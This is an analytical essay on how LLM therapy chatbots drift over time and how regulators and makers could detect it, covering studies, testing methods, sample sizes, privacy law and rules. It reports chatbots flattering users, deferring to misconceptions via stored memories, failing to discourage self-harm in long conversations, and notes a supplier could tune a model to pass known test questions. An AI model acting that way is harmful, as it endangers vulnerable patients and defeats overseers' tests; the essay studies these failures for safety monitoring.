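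Pinning may not fully solve the problem. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names a total of 69,600 times over two months. With each reply, OpenAI returned a code identifying the set-up that had produced it. Four of the names were dated versions, and each of these had at least 37 different codes. The study shows that the set-up varies, but not that the replies get better or worse, because the codes may reflect hardware or software changes that no patient would notice.

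There is one report of a dated version changing its behaviour. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents in eight runs in May 2026 and eight identical runs in June. An effect appeared in every May run but in none of the June runs. The researchers attribute this to a silent update, but it was one small experiment unrelated to therapy.

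### What happens in long conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers had various models write the next reply in 589 stretches of these conversations. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers included 350 more of the preceding messages.

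The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so neither percentage is a good estimate for ordinary patients. The rise is more informative, although some of it could come from a model imitating the bad replies already in the transcript. Imitation doesn't seem to explain all of it. After allowing for such replies, Moore and colleagues found that 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points.

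Tests with simulated patients support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients talk to each of three models for up to 20 turns, and stopped a conversation as soon as the model overstepped a boundary. This happened in 87.3% of the 150 conversations, on average at turn 9. The most common fault was a promise that everything would certainly be fine.

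A constant risk of about 10% per turn would also produce a breach in 87% of conversations, so that figure alone does not show that models weaken as conversations go on. But under a constant risk, breaches would come at about turn 7 on average. The actual breaches came later, which suggests that the risk rose. However, the simulated patients also pressed harder over time, so length alone may not have been the cause.

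Other failures are harder to notice. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a model appeared to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors for suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports on 2,550 test conversations with 17 chatbots in which the user kept refusing suggestions to seek outside help. Some chatbots kept making these suggestions much longer than others, and all four Claude models were among the quickest to stop. Dropping the subject is dangerous when a user has a suicide plan, though it may be tactful when the user is mildly sad.

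Chatbots don't always behave worse as a conversation gets longer. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often at turn 4 and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it increasingly often until near the end. The two models made about the same number of suggestions overall. A test that stopped after four turns would have made GPT-4o look safer than ChatGPT-5.

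### Stored memories and different patients

Many chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to later prompts. *PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as a failure in which a stored belief or trait of the user sways a reply that should not depend on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that the user need not mention the belief again. Suppose a patient tells Seerose in the first week that her friends secretly dislike her, and Seerose stores this as a fact. In the sixth week she asks whether to go to a birthday party, and Seerose suggests a quiet evening at home instead. A reviewer who saw only the sixth week might find nothing wrong.

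*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and five models in synthetic conversations about factual misconceptions. Chatbots with a memory system deferred to users' misconceptions more than chatbots that received the full chat history. Much of the increase arose when the system extracted its notes, possibly because a short note keeps the user's belief but leaves out the chatbot's objection to it. No published study seems to have measured this effect in therapy patients over several weeks. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues tested memory.

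A tool's failure rate can also rise because different people start using it. Suppose Seerose misses 5% of plain hints at suicide and 20% of veiled ones. If one hint in five is veiled, it misses 8% overall. If doctors come to trust the app and prescribe it to more guarded patients, so that half the hints are veiled, it misses 12.5%, even though the software hasn't changed. The FDA told its advisers in November 2025 that generative mental health devices may become less accurate, which it called data drift. Direct measurements from therapy tools are lacking, but Cheng and colleagues found more breaches in Chinese conversations than in English ones, so failure rates can depend on who is using the tool.

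### Why rules about declared changes miss drift

Germany's rule on significant changes works only if the maker notices the change. If the supplier changes the model without announcing it, the maker may not know. If conversations get longer, notes accumulate or the patients are different, the product itself has not changed, so the maker has nothing to declare. Section 18 of the DiGA ordinance defines a significant change partly by its effect on safety, so an unannounced change by the supplier arguably counts, but the section does not require the maker to look for one.

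Ristea and Mavroudis describe the same weakness in audits of AI generally. A certificate remains valid until someone declares a change, which makes sense only if the name on the certificate always refers to the system the auditor examined. American quality rules have a similar gap. According to Lenz, a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative device's performance may drift without any design change.

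BfArM therefore can't infer from a lack of change notices that the listed tool is still the one that was tested, which the sixth premise assumes, so somebody has to test it again.

### Repeating a fixed test

The simplest way to detect undeclared drift is to put the same simulated patients through the tool at regular intervals. *Beyond Simulations* compared Ash with three GPT models by putting McBain and colleagues' 30 questions about suicide to them, again 100 times each, and having an AI grader assess the replies. A maker could run the same test every month on one product. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to catch a supplier changing its model without notice.

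*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh one, and proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions give different types of response. For Seerose, the types might be continuing the exercise, asking about suicide and alerting a clinician. If the type differs in 40 of 1,000 cases, drift is 4%. Even if the failure rate is unchanged because 20 replies have improved and 20 have got worse, the measure shows which cases clinicians should examine. But it can't detect a reply that has become more flattering without changing type, and part of the 4% will be ordinary variation.

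To find out whether failures have become more common, the maker compares two failure rates, *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after. The number of test conversations it needs for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations per version.

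| Failure rate before and after | Test conversations per version |
| --- | --- |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, the maker needs about ten times as many conversations to detect a doubling in its rate. Software can run 2,300 conversations overnight, and perhaps 23,500, but somebody has to check the grading. For rarer failures, testing difficult cases makes more sense. If Seerose already fails on 10% of very veiled hints, 200 conversations with such hints are enough to detect a doubling. This test wouldn't measure how often real patients meet the fault, but a doubling would be a good reason to investigate.

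Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a nightly test of an unchanged tool would raise about 18 a year, half of them for apparent improvements. A 0.1% level would reduce that to about one every three years, but the maker would then need about 5,000 conversations per version to detect the rise from 1% to 2%.

The test has to use the finished app. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer API as in ChatGPT. The test also needs some conversations of several hundred messages and some simulated patients with weeks of stored notes. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conversation reconstructed in a single prompt differs in several ways from a real one, so pasting in an old transcript may not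 be an adequate substitute. No fixed test can detect changes in real patients, because its simulated patients stay the same.

### Reviewing real conversations and setting alarms

Only real conversations show how patients have changed. Clinicians who review them should read some from start to finish, because a reply that looks harmless on its own may come at the end of a gradual decline. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes the clinical case for this, arguing that some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A sensible sample would therefore include extra patients who have used the tool heavily or for a long time.

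Reading 2,300 conversations at ten minutes each takes about 380 hours, and the maker must read a similar number from the earlier period for comparison. Reviewers also disagree. When two research assistants graded the same replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores correlated at only 0.41. Sampling is therefore better at discovering new kinds of failure than at measuring small changes in a known one. The maker can track changes in its patients with less work by recording their starting depression scores, their languages and the share of hints that are veiled.

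Automated alarms can check more widely, and one type monitors the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training from a single word fragment of output, but it works only where the supplier reveals those probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of generated text instead. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the task as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and cost. These alarms detect that a model has changed but not whether patients are worse off, so an alarm should trigger the longer conduct test.

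The other type of alarm monitors the conversations. According to Innolitics, the FDA is asking whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. This is difficult because bad replies are rare. At the rate in the Therabot trial, a tool that sends 260,000 replies a month would send about 130 bad ones. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would add 2,600 false alarms, about 20 for every bad reply. Clinicians could probably check only a sample of the flagged replies.

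### The privacy cost of reading therapy conversations

Privacy is a strong reason to begin testing with simulated patients. Real therapy conversations are health data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company may process such data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or a law that protects the safety of medical devices, and may use no more of it than it needs. If a fixed test can detect a supplier's unannounced change, the company will find it hard to justify reading transcripts for that purpose. It has a better case for reading them when it is looking for changes among the patients.

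The 2020 version of the DiGA ordinance also requires the patient's consent and allows data processing only for listed purposes. These include treatment and, with separate consent, keeping the app working and developing it further. In January 2026 the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit added compiling outcome data and proving that an app helps patients remain able to work, but no purpose that mentions checking conversations for drift. A maker might argue that such checks are part of safe treatment or that device law requires them. If it has to rely on the separate consent, some patients will refuse, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive things to say.

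Long conversations are the most useful for studying drift, but they are also the hardest to anonymise. Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details in transcripts, and then eight members of the team searched for any it had missed. They could do this for stretches of up to 20 messages, but judged that they could not reliably anonymise much longer ones and did not release them.

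Supervision reduces the conflict. A therapist who is treating the patient already has a reason to read the sessions, and could tell the maker that a reply was unsafe, what kind of fault it had and which version produced it, without sharing the conversation itself. No therapist reads an unsupervised tool's sessions, so its maker must either ask patients to let a stranger read their conversations or rely mostly on software.

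### What the rules require, and who should do the testing

None of the duties now in force tells a maker to repeat a conduct test at set intervals.

| | In force | Proposed or not yet in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Makers report significant changes and collect outcome data | Nothing specific to drift in the 2026 amendment |
| European Union | Makers monitor devices in use, and report serious incidents and significant increases in lesser ones | The AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk medical devices, from August 2028 |
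| United States | Makers report certain adverse events and verify design changes | Repeated benchmarks, clinician review of samples, monitoring for drift |

The EU duty to report significant increases could cover drift, since a doubling of bad replies may qualify even if no patient is seriously harmed. But a maker can report the doubling only if it has been counting bad replies. The American proposals come from the FDA's non-binding discussion paper of August 2026. Arnold & Porter note that the agency is also asking how makers should detect changes to a supplier's model.

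The FDA had already asked for comments in 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring. *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), the law firm Venable's account of that November's advisory meeting, lists among the unresolved questions what notice a maker should give when a device stops working as intended. The advisers also warned that companies might use FDA approval to shield themselves from lawsuits while their devices changed in ways the agency had never reviewed.

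Makers have to do much of the monitoring because they hold the transcripts and can restore an old version within hours. Giving the transcripts to an outside body would also let more people read what patients said. But makers have the most to gain from passing the tests, and Ristea and Mavroudis add that a supplier who recognised the test questions could tune a new model to answer them as the old one did.

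An outside tester with simulated patients avoids most of these problems. BfArM could have an independent institute repeat the German conduct test, suggested earlier for new applications, on each listed LLM tool every month, using secret cases and accounts that look like patients'. At 2,300 conversations a month, the institute would have a good chance of noticing within weeks that a failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. It would not need to read patients' conversations or wait for the maker to declare a change.
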